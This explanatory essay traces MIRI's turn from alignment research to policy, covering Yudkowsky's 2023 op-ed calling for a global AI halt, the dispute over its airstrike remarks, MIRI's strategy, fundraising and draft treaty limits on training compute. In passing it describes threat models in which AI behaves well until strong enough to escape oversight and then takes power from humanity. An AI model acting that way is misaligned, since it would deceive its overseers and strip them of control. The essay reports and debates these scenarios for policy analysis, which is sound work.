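Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter, and on 29 March TIME published his reasons under the title "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He respected the signatories and thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he believed they understated the danger and asked for too little. They had written about "human-competitive" AI, while he worried about what would happen once AI became smarter than people. He thought a lab might cross that threshold without noticing.

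He also thought six months was far too short. AI researchers had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas to GPT-4, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take half as long, or about 30 years. He said he would have backed a six-month pause if anyone had a plan for survival that needed only six months. As he saw it, OpenAI planned to have a future AI solve alignment, and DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had no plan at all.

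### The demands and the reasons for them

Yudkowsky's first demand was an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the computations that produce AI models. It had to be indefinite because nobody could say when the safety research would be finished, and worldwide because an unaligned superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere. A rule binding everyone would also address a collective action problem he described in the industry. Many researchers, he wrote, privately expected a catastrophe but kept working because they believed others would carry on if they quit.

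Yudkowsky allowed no exceptions for governments or militaries. He argued that a superintelligence "can have no true owner", so an army that built one would die along with everyone else. He also argued that an exemption would undermine diplomacy, because China would have to see that the United States was giving up the technology and not reserving it for itself. If he had been free to write the law as he liked, he might have exempted AI that worked only on biology and biotechnology, provided that nobody trained it on text from the internet or to the point where it began to talk or plan. He would have dropped this exemption if it complicated matters.

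Yudkowsky next called for governments to shut down the large GPU clusters and limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system. They would lower the limit over the years, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. If better algorithms halved the computation needed every year, then after three years a fixed limit would allow a system that had originally needed eight times the limit. Yudkowsky did not say what the first limit should be or how quickly it should fall. Governments would also track every GPU sold, since they could not enforce a limit without knowing who had enough chips to exceed it. They would immediately make agreements to keep developers from moving abroad.

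In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had objected to a halt on the grounds that GPUs were everywhere and algorithms kept improving. Tracking the chips addresses the first problem, and lowering the limit over time addresses the second, at least for a while. If algorithms kept improving for long enough, the limit would eventually have to cover ordinary computers, a problem Yudkowsky does not address in the op-ed.

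A single determined government could defeat the moratorium by refusing to take part. If intelligence services found such a country building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wanted the others to fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI ranked above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs.

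### What he added on the next two days

The sentence about airstrikes drew most of the attention, and Yudkowsky replied to critics in notes on 30 and 31 March. In the first, he wrote that all law rests on force, because people who defy the law go to jail and the police may shoot those who try to escape. He argued that an effective treaty may likewise mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He credited George Orwell and Robert Heinlein with teaching him that a writer should admit such harms openly, and said he had done so partly to help people who wanted to argue that the treaty was not worth the harm.

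The second note corrected the impression that Yudkowsky had proposed nuclear strikes on countries that stayed out of the agreement. He meant that the allies should destroy a dangerous datacenter by conventional means even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted the allies to announce their intentions well in advance because he thought both world wars began when countries were unclear about what would make them fight.

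Yudkowsky also admitted that he did not expect any government to adopt the policy. He wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options because he doubted that this "last resort" was available at all, and that he still expected everyone to die. In 2022, MIRI's staff had said they were not campaigning for a halt because a campaign would almost certainly fail. Yudkowsky still thought it would probably fail, but he no longer treated that as a reason to keep quiet.

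### The risk of nuclear war

Yudkowsky had explicitly said he was prepared to risk a nuclear war, but he did not call for a nuclear first strike in the op-ed, as some critics claimed. He blamed the misreading on people who had lied about the article, though his own earlier remarks may have contributed to it. On *Bankless* in February, he had asked how the world could ever arrive at a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a GPU cluster. He meant to show how remote such an agreement was, not to propose one, but someone who had heard the interview could easily have read the op-ed in March with that scenario in mind.

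Whether bombing a datacenter is worth the risk of nuclear war depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the probability that the datacenter would kill everyone if nobody stopped it, *n* the probability that bombing it would start a nuclear war, and *h* the badness of that war as a fraction of the badness of extinction. If the bombing works and other harms are ignored, it is the lesser evil when *a* is greater than *n* × *h*. For someone who puts *a* close to 1, as Yudkowsky did for a sufficiently powerful AI, this holds for almost any *n* and *h*. For someone who puts *a* at 1 percent, *n* at 10 percent and *h* at one half, *n* × *h* is 5 percent, so bombing is the greater evil. One reader, who put the chance of doom below 20 percent, granted that the plan made sense for someone as sure as Yudkowsky but called it insane at estimates like their own.

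Even for people who share Yudkowsky's pessimism, *a* might be small for the particular datacenter being struck. He held that nobody can calculate how much computation is too much, so a cautious limit would forbid many clusters that would in fact have been harmless. The best reply is that the allies would also be protecting the agreement, because if they let one country break the rules, others would follow. That argument is reasonable and familiar from nuclear deterrence, but it makes the case for any particular strike depend on predictions about politics as well as on how dangerous AI is.

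Yudkowsky's argument for announcing the policy is stronger than his argument for having it. Suppose the allies were determined to bomb a large Russian cluster and Russia believed they would back down. Russia might build the cluster, the allies would bomb it, and Russia might then carry out a threat it had expected never to need. Yudkowsky pointed out that a clear warning would help here even if the allies were mistaken about AI. But this assumes they have already decided to strike, so it gives an undecided government no reason to commit itself.

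### Striking a country that signed nothing

Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements, including those on nuclear weapons, bind only the countries that join them, and that threatening to bomb a country that had not joined would be extraordinary. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. Without the strike, he argued, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait nine years later.

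Osirak shows that one country can destroy another's dangerous facility before it is finished without starting a larger war. But it is a poor legal precedent, since the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so we can learn little from it about striking a nuclear-armed country, the case that worried Yudkowsky's critics most. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three datacenters belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes. Datacenters are clearly easy to hit, but this attack is not a close precedent either. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own datacenters in the middle of a war, which is very different from a coalition bombing a country at peace because of what it might build.

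Yudkowsky could not meet this objection by simply giving up the strikes, because the threat against non-party states allows the plan to work without universal consent. He wrote that the plan would be impossible if every country on Earth had to sign voluntarily. He thought it would be extraordinary but possible for a coalition of nuclear powers to decide that they did not want to die and to act on that decision even if, for example, Russia stayed out.

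The podcaster Liron Shapira, who debated the op-ed with John Alioto in 2026, argued that its proposal had the same structure as any proposal for international law. That is true of the rules for member states, which would agree to be bound. Enforcing the treaty against states that have not joined requires an argument closer to self-defence, that the rest of the world has not consented to being killed by their datacenters. The strength of that argument again depends on how likely a datacenter is to kill anyone, and a government that thought the danger imaginary would see an attack on its datacenter as an ordinary act of war.

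Export controls are an alternative to force against countries that stay out. In December 2023 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, proposed that a coalition use them to stop non-members from importing advanced chips or acquiring the means to make them. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), which he submitted to the US Senate, he argued that this would make it essentially impossible for non-members to train smarter-than-human AI. He did not mention airstrikes. If the controls worked, the coalition would rarely face the choice Yudkowsky described, but it would need to control nearly all of the world's chip production and catch smugglers. MIRI's later treaty drafts describe enforcement in more detail.

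### Private violence

Some critics accused Yudkowsky of advocating violence, and others worried that his warnings would inspire it. A reader who believes a company is about to kill every child on Earth might conclude that attacking its offices is self-defence.

Yudkowsky answered the accusation in his note of 30 March by distinguishing lawful force from unlawful force. He thinks laws that prevent people from building housing are wrong and ultimately rest on force, but he does not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforces them. He thinks a gunman who said the councillor had been "violent" first would be misusing the word. He added that people who described his call for a treaty as a call for violence might themselves be encouraging terrorism by erasing the difference between lawful and unlawful force. He qualified the distinction, writing that not all lawful force is good and that one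 can make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery.

The worry became more pressing in 2026, when acts of violence led people to argue about the op-ed again. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky added the practical argument that stopping one company, researcher or country's datacenter would not change where the world was heading, because others would continue. Only a global treaty covering the specialised hardware, he argued, could do that.

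This argument should persuade someone who accepts the rest of Yudkowsky's views, since it relies on the same premise as his demand for a worldwide moratorium. It might not persuade someone who would be satisfied with a delay. MIRI staff had argued in 2022 that an individual company could gain a little time by pausing, and an attacker might hope to achieve the same by force. To persuade that person, Yudkowsky has to rely more on the value of law itself, and on his older warning that people who break their ethical rules to save the world usually fail and lose the trust of everyone they need.

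Nobody has shown that the op-ed caused any particular attack. Things other than warnings about extinction can also make people desperate. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) interviewed experts who put part of the blame on enthusiasts who describe AI as both inevitable and disruptive. People who hear that AI will upend their lives and that nothing can stop it may feel they have no peaceful options left. On that view, a visible political route to slowing AI down could make violence less likely, though this too is a guess.

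### Attention from Washington

The op-ed was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week. On 30 March, the day after it appeared, Peter Doocy of Fox News (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*) brought it up at a White House press briefing. According to the official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (White House, 2023), he first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. He then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked the press secretary whether she agreed that this did not sound good.

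People in the room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. She replied that the administration had a "comprehensive process" and pointed to a document on AI and civil rights from the previous October. After more laughter, she thanked him for the drama and moved on. The next reporter apologised for raising "a little more serious topic" and asked about an American journalist whom Russia had detained.

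A year later, *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) described the exchange to MIRI's supporters as "concerned questioning", which was generous. The exchange showed that the op-ed had reached the White House within a day, as very little writing about alignment had done before, but nobody there treated a worldwide moratorium as a serious option.

MIRI had better reason to be encouraged in May, when the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, as well as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited researchers in the field. MIRI was especially pleased that the statement was only about extinction and that any politician could understand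 it.

After that, the risk was much harder to dismiss as one man's obsession. But the statement contained no policy, so someone who wanted to halt AI development could sign it, and so could someone who thought the best protection was for a careful company to build AGI first. The executives who signed kept running the projects that Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down.

Governments began to act that autumn, but on a much smaller scale than he had asked for. In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on some large models. In November the British government held an international summit on AI safety. Six months later, MIRI said the summit's results seemed limited.

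On 6 December Bourgon attended one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums. Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) describes these as closed-door sessions meant to prepare for legislation. The subject was "doomsday scenarios", and the guests ranged from a trade union official to a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, asked each of them for their "p(doom)", AI researchers' slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. According to a Tech Policy Press report that MIRI quotes, they had thirty seconds or less to give it and a matching "p(hope)". In its strategy update a month later, MIRI wrote that it would not have predicted this level of interest at the start of the year.

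Bourgon's written statement was a more cautious version of the op-ed, and a senator could have supported several of its proposals without believing that AI would kill everyone. He asked for a global coalition whose members would neither build smarter-than-human AI nor allow anyone else to, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. As first steps, he suggested that Congress create a registry of advanced chips, recording their location, owner and purpose, and that it explore an alliance to keep the most powerful chips in a few monitored clusters, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted a US office with the power to license the most advanced AI development.

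The senators listened to Bourgon but showed little sign of agreeing with him. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported that the guests also disagreed with one another about how near or how serious the danger was. In his *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer mentioned the pause letter and asked whether other countries would follow if the United States restrained its own developers, the question the op-ed had tried to answer. His *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) listed four points he thought everyone could agree on. He supported guardrails and thought the federal government should help ensure that alignment research happened quickly and in the United States, but he did not mention a halt. He also said that competition from open-source developers could improve safety if the leading companies took a more open approach, whereas Bourgon wanted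 to keep advanced systems away from anyone careless or malicious.

The Senate held a second forum that day, on national security. The guests said they had concentrated on the need to invest in AI to keep up with China, whereas Yudkowsky had asked governments to stop treating AI as a contest between nations.

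## 2024: MIRI reorganises around policy and communications

In January 2024, a month after he spoke at the Senate forum, Malo Bourgon published a new strategy for MIRI with three objectives. The first, policy, was to make it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. The second, communications, was to explain MIRI's view of the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the policy goal. The third was research. Some of it would still be alignment research, but MIRI had become more doubtful that this could succeed unless governments first slowed AI down.

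Bourgon gave two reasons for the new order of priorities. MIRI had grown less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public reaction to its warnings in 2023 had given it some hope of a political one. Until recently, he wrote, an international agreement had looked so difficult that MIRI put much more hope in using aligned AI to stop dangerous AI from spreading, even though alignment research was progressing slowly.

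Bourgon wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", and that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. He also thought the work might help later, because if AI caused a major disaster that humanity survived, alarmed governments could build on whatever precedents and plans already existed.

MIRI's researchers thought the campaign had little time. In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of them when they expected AGI. The median answer was 9 years, or about 2032, which was somewhat sooner than senior staff had expected in 2017. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52. The poll explains the researchers' hurry, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the people polled had chosen to work at MIRI.

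Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI hired in 2023 to manage its research, published her dissent in a footnote to the strategy. She agreed that policy and communications work could help in the short term, but thought that MIRI's real advantage was in research. She wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards and ways to measure compliance with them. She also wanted MIRI to aim its arguments at government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in the AI companies, and to rely less on philosophical arguments for the general public. She did not expect much from regulation within one to three years. Nearly two years later, *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* conceded that world leaders were still far from coordinating a response, which fits her forecast. This doesn't show that her plan would have worked better, since the companies did not stop either.

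### Saying it bluntly

In May, MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, explained how MIRI would try to persuade people. She wrote that the objective was to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier AI, worldwide. Duleba had managed software teams at Google and then worked as a relationship counsellor before taking the job.

Duleba's main worry was compromise. Legislators normally build a majority by giving up part of what they want, and she expected this to weaken any law meant to prevent extinction until it no longer worked. She thought legislators would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

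Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, stay close to what politicians already found acceptable, and save up credibility. She refused, for three reasons. Many other organisations were already doing this, and some of their staff privately agreed with MIRI while publicly saying something milder. She also thought audiences notice political manoeuvring and discount it. Most importantly, she believed that a mild message could not motivate such drastic measures. She accepted that some people might stop inviting MIRI to things.

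MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Since many of them could not judge the technical claims, MIRI also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the public, because elected politicians respond to voters. It did not expect to win over a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think it had to. But it still wanted to argue with technical readers, because they were best able to find its mistakes.

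Duleba also listed what her team would leave to others. It would not organise protests, though some staff attended them privately. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because she thought it would be too late by the time anyone could demonstrate the most worrying ones. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because he was already short of time and energy and MIRI wanted someone else as its spokesperson.

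Some readers doubted the reasoning about tone. One pointed out that the professionals who recommend caution already know that audiences discount political speech. Blunt warnings might cause a backlash or make AI risk a partisan issue. Rob Bensinger's view, shared by other MIRI staff, was that slowly building connections suits ordinary causes, where there is time and a partial win is worth having. The reader answered that he expected AGI later than MIRI did and was less pessimistic, so he saw more to lose from a gamble. The real disagreement seems to be about these forecasts, since a risky campaign can do little harm if everyone is otherwise almost certain to die, but could do a great deal if the world is more likely than not to be fine.

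A second dispute concerned whether MIRI met its own standard of candour. One commenter objected to the flat statement that misaligned AI will "kill everyone", arguing that an AI that had taken over might well leave many people alive. Keeping them alive would take perhaps a millionth of its resources, so it would need to care about them only very slightly. He put the chance of human extinction after a complete AI takeover at 20 percent, and the chance that more than a billion people would die or suffer something as bad at 50 percent.

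Duleba replied that audiences would not find such scenarios reassuring, and that explaining the more exotic ones was a poor use of "weirdness points". Another reader pointed out that she had just rejected advice to save that kind of credibility. A colleague of hers gave a better defence, saying that he thought the survival of a flourishing human population was extremely unlikely and that he would stop using such confident language if he gave it even a 10 percent chance. On that account MIRI was saying what it believed, but someone who hears only the slogan can't tell how much of it depends on a contested estimate. The estimate matters less for policy, since the commenter also thought an AI takeover would be a catastrophe.

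### The off switch

MIRI asked governments that were unwilling to halt AI development to at least build an off switch, meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous development quickly if they later decided to. Duleba's definition included international controls on computing power sufficient to halt any dangerous project, and a streamlined procedure for using them.

The request is easier to support than a halt, because a politician who thinks the danger is uncertain can still want the option to halt. But a government cannot switch off projects it doesn't know about, so it would need much of the monitoring that a halt would require, and the cooperation of other countries.

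Deciding when to use the off switch is the harder problem. Duleba thought that nobody could demonstrate the most dangerous abilities in time, and Yudkowsky expected an AI to behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. If they were right, there might be no clear signal. Bourgon hoped that a smaller disaster would come first, but that depends on luck. The off switch is therefore more useful to people who expect warnings than to people who share MIRI's full view.

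A member of the United Nations' advisory body on AI said that its interim report recommended off switches as part of an emergency response capacity, but that the rest of the report assumed AI would not be a big deal any time soon.

Another commenter doubted that controls on computing power would gain much time. He argued that researchers mostly improve algorithms with small test runs, so a ban on training runs larger than the existing record would hardly slow them, and guessed that it would less than double the time remaining. Duleba answered that powerful people therefore had to understand the problem itself, so that they could adapt the rules as conditions changed. She called MIRI's proposals "an incredible longshot" and told another reader that "we mostly just expect to die", but MIRI staff had decided to keep trying as long as they could see any way forward.

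### New teams, and the end of an old one

MIRI's leadership had already changed in 2023. Bourgon, who had run daily operations for years, replaced Soares as chief executive. Soares became president, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. Soares said that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use the new political openings. According to MIRI, the three men disagreed about which technical research was promising, so the board gave each a separate research budget.

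At the start of 2024 the communications team consisted of Duleba and Bensinger. It hired three more people by the end of April. The team planned two kinds of work, which Duleba called "rock" and "wave". It started with rock, which meant things that would stay useful for years, such as a new website, a book and an online reference. Wave meant quick responses to the news.

MIRI also set up a technical governance team to study how regulation of advanced AI could work. It began with Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and Stewart wrote in April that MIRI wanted the team to have five to eight people by the end of the year. Its first tasks included looking for weaknesses in AI companies' safety policies and answering requests for comment from bodies such as the US standards agency NIST. This work was close to the research Thiergart had asked for in her dissent, although she had wanted research to remain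 a larger part of MIRI's work.

The agent foundations team, which worked on the mathematics of idealised reasoners, left at the end of June. Bourgon had written in January that MIRI was continuing its alignment programmes and expanding its research staff. But Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected its work to produce significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the researchers a different focus, or letting them continue as an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided to part ways with them. According to the newsletter, Scott Garrabrant and the others would continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been unemployed for a little over a month.

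One reader asked why an organisation that wanted a halt would stop sponsoring research that people might need during it. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in this line of work, though he thought its existence was good for the world and MIRI still paid for some other alignment research. Another reader, who was helping the team find a new home, at first thought the decision was a serious mistake. After talking to the researchers, he concluded that they would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work.

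### Who would pay for it

MIRI grew little at first after its change of strategy. Its spending had peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and fallen to $5.4 million in 2022. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and about $7.1 million in 2025, and its central budget estimate for 2026 was $8 million. The 2026 budget included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which was now mostly governance work.

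MIRI had planned a fundraiser for the end of 2024, its first since 2019. It dropped the plan because it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well, leaving it with $16 million, enough for just over two years. But MIRI warned that it did not know how many donors to its alignment research would also fund a political campaign.

MIRI set a target of $6 million for its December 2025 fundraiser. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making programme, added $1.6 million. More than half of the donors were new, but the returning ones gave 62 percent of the money. The total of $3.4 million was a record for a MIRI fundraiser but only 57 percent of the target. Then an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz,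 a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, roughly tripling MIRI's reserves. The new strategy could therefore attract money, but MIRI's room to grow depended heavily on Moskovitz, whose gift made up about 60 percent of the combined $16.3 million.

### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, started the longest argument under Duleba's post. He put the risk of doom below 20 percent and believed several people at MIRI put it above 80. He complained that they rarely made distinctive predictions about what would happen before extinction. He argued that anyone who understands AI well enough to be confident of extinction should also be able to make surprising predictions about the years before it, and said he knew of no important ones that MIRI had got right in twenty years.

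Yudkowsky responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps toward them. For example, nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will still be there after an hour is about one in a billion billion. A person who plays the chess program Stockfish cannot foresee its moves but can be sure of losing. Chemists can often say where a reaction will end up without being able to observe the unstable stages on the way. Barnett accepted that such cases exist, but said that there are strong empirical and theoretical reasons to expect chemicals to settle into an equilibrium, and that he had seen no comparable argument about AGI. He thought the chess comparison relied on unstated assumptions, such as that humanity will face a single opponent that wants to beat it. Another commenter added that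 a good long-range theory usually yields predictions about the middle as well, just as a scientist who forecasts the climate of 2100 also has a forecast for 2040.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose views were closer to MIRI's, later discussed this with Barnett in person. He concluded that it is misleading to call one theory unfalsifiable when its rival makes the same predictions. If pessimists and optimists both expect AI to look helpful until it is too late to matter, years of helpful AI are not evidence for either side. He thought MIRI was better at making specific predictions than most participants in the debate, though not the best, and that both he and Barnett had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

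Kokotajlo is right about the logic, but it helps MIRI less than it might seem. Someone who starts at 20 percent stays there if the evidence favors neither side, and MIRI was asking governments to act as if the figure were much higher. Besides the missing predictions, Barnett had another objection that better forecasts from MIRI would not have settled. He expected AI to save many lives and make people much richer, and he thought a pause would mostly delay these benefits without making AI much safer.

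He returned to the theme after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that readers would expect the book to be full of evidence for its title but would not find it. They published the essay on the website of their AI company, Mechanize. The company gave them a commercial interest in the question, but that does not affect whether MIRI's theory can be tested.

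### If alignment appears to improve

Wei Dai, who had criticised MIRI's earlier plan to build an AI itself, thought MIRI was now too confident in the opposite direction. In a comment on the January post, he asked why it relied so heavily on the claim that alignment is very hard. He warned that if alignment seemed to make progress over the next few years, MIRI and its allies would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other reasons for slowing down. This would happen even if the progress was an illusion, as long as most people could not recognise it as one.

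Dai counted any future that loses most of its potential value as doom. He put the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50 percent. He thought the chance was also about 50 percent even if alignment succeeded, because people might, for example, misuse the power that an obedient AI gave them. Together these estimates give a 75 percent chance of doom, which would fall only to 50 percent if someone solved alignment.

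A MIRI employee replied that the organisation should say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong. He said he would be much less keen on government intervention if he expected researchers to solve alignment in time. He added that policymakers did not have to accept MIRI's whole view, and could easily check that the problem was unsolved and that experts disagreed about how to solve it. He also thought it dangerous to emphasise misuse, because a government that fears bad people using a powerful AI has a reason to build one first.

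This is an honest answer about MIRI's own reputation, but it does not address Dai's further worry that MIRI's mistakes could discredit everyone who wants a pause, including those with different reasons. The case he imagined is also realistic, because when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on Anthropic's tests in 2025, it was unclear how much of the improvement was genuine.

### Researchers in politics

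A sympathetic reader of the January post wondered whether people MIRI had recruited for their technical knowledge could switch to policy and outreach. As a tax-exempt charity, MIRI also faced US restrictions on lobbying, so it had to leave some of the political work to other organisations.

The first year was slow. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Mitchell Howe described how staff who agreed about the danger disagreed about their audience. Senior staff knew the many ways clever readers misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to ordinary people. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work. The team missed its launch dates for the website, and toward the end of the year Duleba stepped back from managing the team to work with Yudkowsky. Some staff were disappointed by how little they had published. Howe wrote that in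 2025 they planned to err in the other direction and speak up in time, even if they were not fully satisfied with the wording.

When MIRI posted its update at the end of 2024, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum said it gave barely any details of the year's work and asked why anyone should donate. A member of MIRI's communications team replied that most of the effort had gone into hiring and long projects not yet announced, and that it was reasonable for donors to wait. Duleba had earlier declined to give dates or measurable targets, arguing that people are more likely to finish big projects if they don't announce them first. This left supporters with little to judge the new strategy by until the book appeared.

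By the end of 2025, the governance team had taken part in the working groups for the European Union's code of practice on AI, and one of its researchers, Aaron Scher, had been invited to brief the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers on verification. Bourgon had testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. In an appeal for donations, MIRI also said that people in government and at think tanks found the team's papers useful. Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers were still holding most of the meetings with policymakers themselves, and MIRI was looking for people with policy experience to join them. In 2026 it added the quick responses it had postponed in 2024, with short policy memos and a news channel called AI StopWatch.

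## 2024 to 2026: how the proposed halt would be defined, verified and enforced

A treaty to stop AI development needs exact limits, a way to check that countries keep to them, and rules for dealing with countries that refuse to join. MIRI's technical governance team began with verification, and Lisa Thiergart and Aaron Scher published a study of it in November 2024. Six months later Scher and Peter Barnett published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which lists about 400 research questions and compares four ways governments might respond as AI overtakes human experts.

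### Four possible futures

Barnett and Scher judged each future by four dangers. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and take power from humanity, probably killing everyone. The second is misuse, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example by making a biological weapon. The other two are a war between great powers and "lock-in", in which harmful values or a worldwide authoritarian regime become permanent.

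| Future | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Build the means to stop dangerous AI together, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The United States races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Leave most decisions to the companies, as now | High | High | Mid | Mid |
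| Threat of Sabotage | Hold rivals back by threatening to wreck their AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher thought an American project would have to do too many difficult things at once. It would need to stay ahead of other countries without provoking a war, keep its models away from terrorists, control systems that nobody knows how to align, and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. They expected the light-touch approach to last only until AI mattered enough to armies and economies that governments stepped in. Until then, companies would probably release powerful models openly, which would be dangerous because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

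The sabotage scenario resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The scenario requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to see their progress and interfere. This may be possible while training takes many thousands of chips, but Barnett and Scher were unsure how long that would last.

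They concluded that only the halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, from April 2026, reaches the same conclusion.

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgement, and they apply to a halt that governments have already achieved. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving one separately, as a drawback. The halt does at least as well as every other future on all four dangers, so it would still rank first for a reader who ignored loss of control. But the table has no column for the delay to AI's benefits, which they also list as a drawback. Someone who thinks the dangers are small and the benefits large could accept every rating and still prefer another future.

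### The limits on training

In November 2025 Scher and Barnett, with their colleagues David Abecassis and Brian Abeyta, published a draft of the treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has fifteen articles, most with notes on the reasoning and on precedents in earlier treaties. The authors call the numbers in the draft best guesses.

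Under Article I, member states would neither build superintelligence nor let anyone in their territory build it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system met that definition, so members would assume that any developer who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

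The limits in Article IV therefore do most of the legal work. They count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run:

- **Up to 10²² FLOP**, anyone may train a model without asking.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP**, the developer must first submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
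- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, training is illegal unless the governing body grants an exception, for example for self-driving cars, medical technology or safety evaluations.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released many of them for anyone to download. Governments could not realistically stop people from using these models, but they could try to stop anyone from making them much more capable.

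These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times what the draft would allow. The draft limits computation as a substitute for the preferred option, limiting what AI systems can do, because computation can be measured but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the Secretary-General's scientific advisers, makes the same point and adds that only a few companies have enough computing power to matter.

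Arms control treaties have often used numerical limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what navies already had, so its members scrapped dozens of large warships. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Unlike a cap on explosive power, a fixed cap on computation would become less restrictive over time, because developers learn to get more ability out of the same amount of computation every year.

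### How long a fixed limit would last

Article V allows unregistered clusters of AI chips up to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold is based partly on how long such a cluster would take to reach the training limits.

One H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. The authors assumed 8-bit training in which the chips achieve half their theoretical speed. They called this realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips would then perform

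16 × (2 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

At that speed, someone with a cluster of unregistered chips could train a model large enough to need approval (10²² FLOP) in 7.3 days, but would need two years to train one large enough to be illegal (10²⁴ FLOP).

The conference version of the draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If researchers kept up that pace, the 16 chips would match the abilities of the original 10²⁴ FLOP model sooner and sooner:

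| Years of further progress | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2 years |
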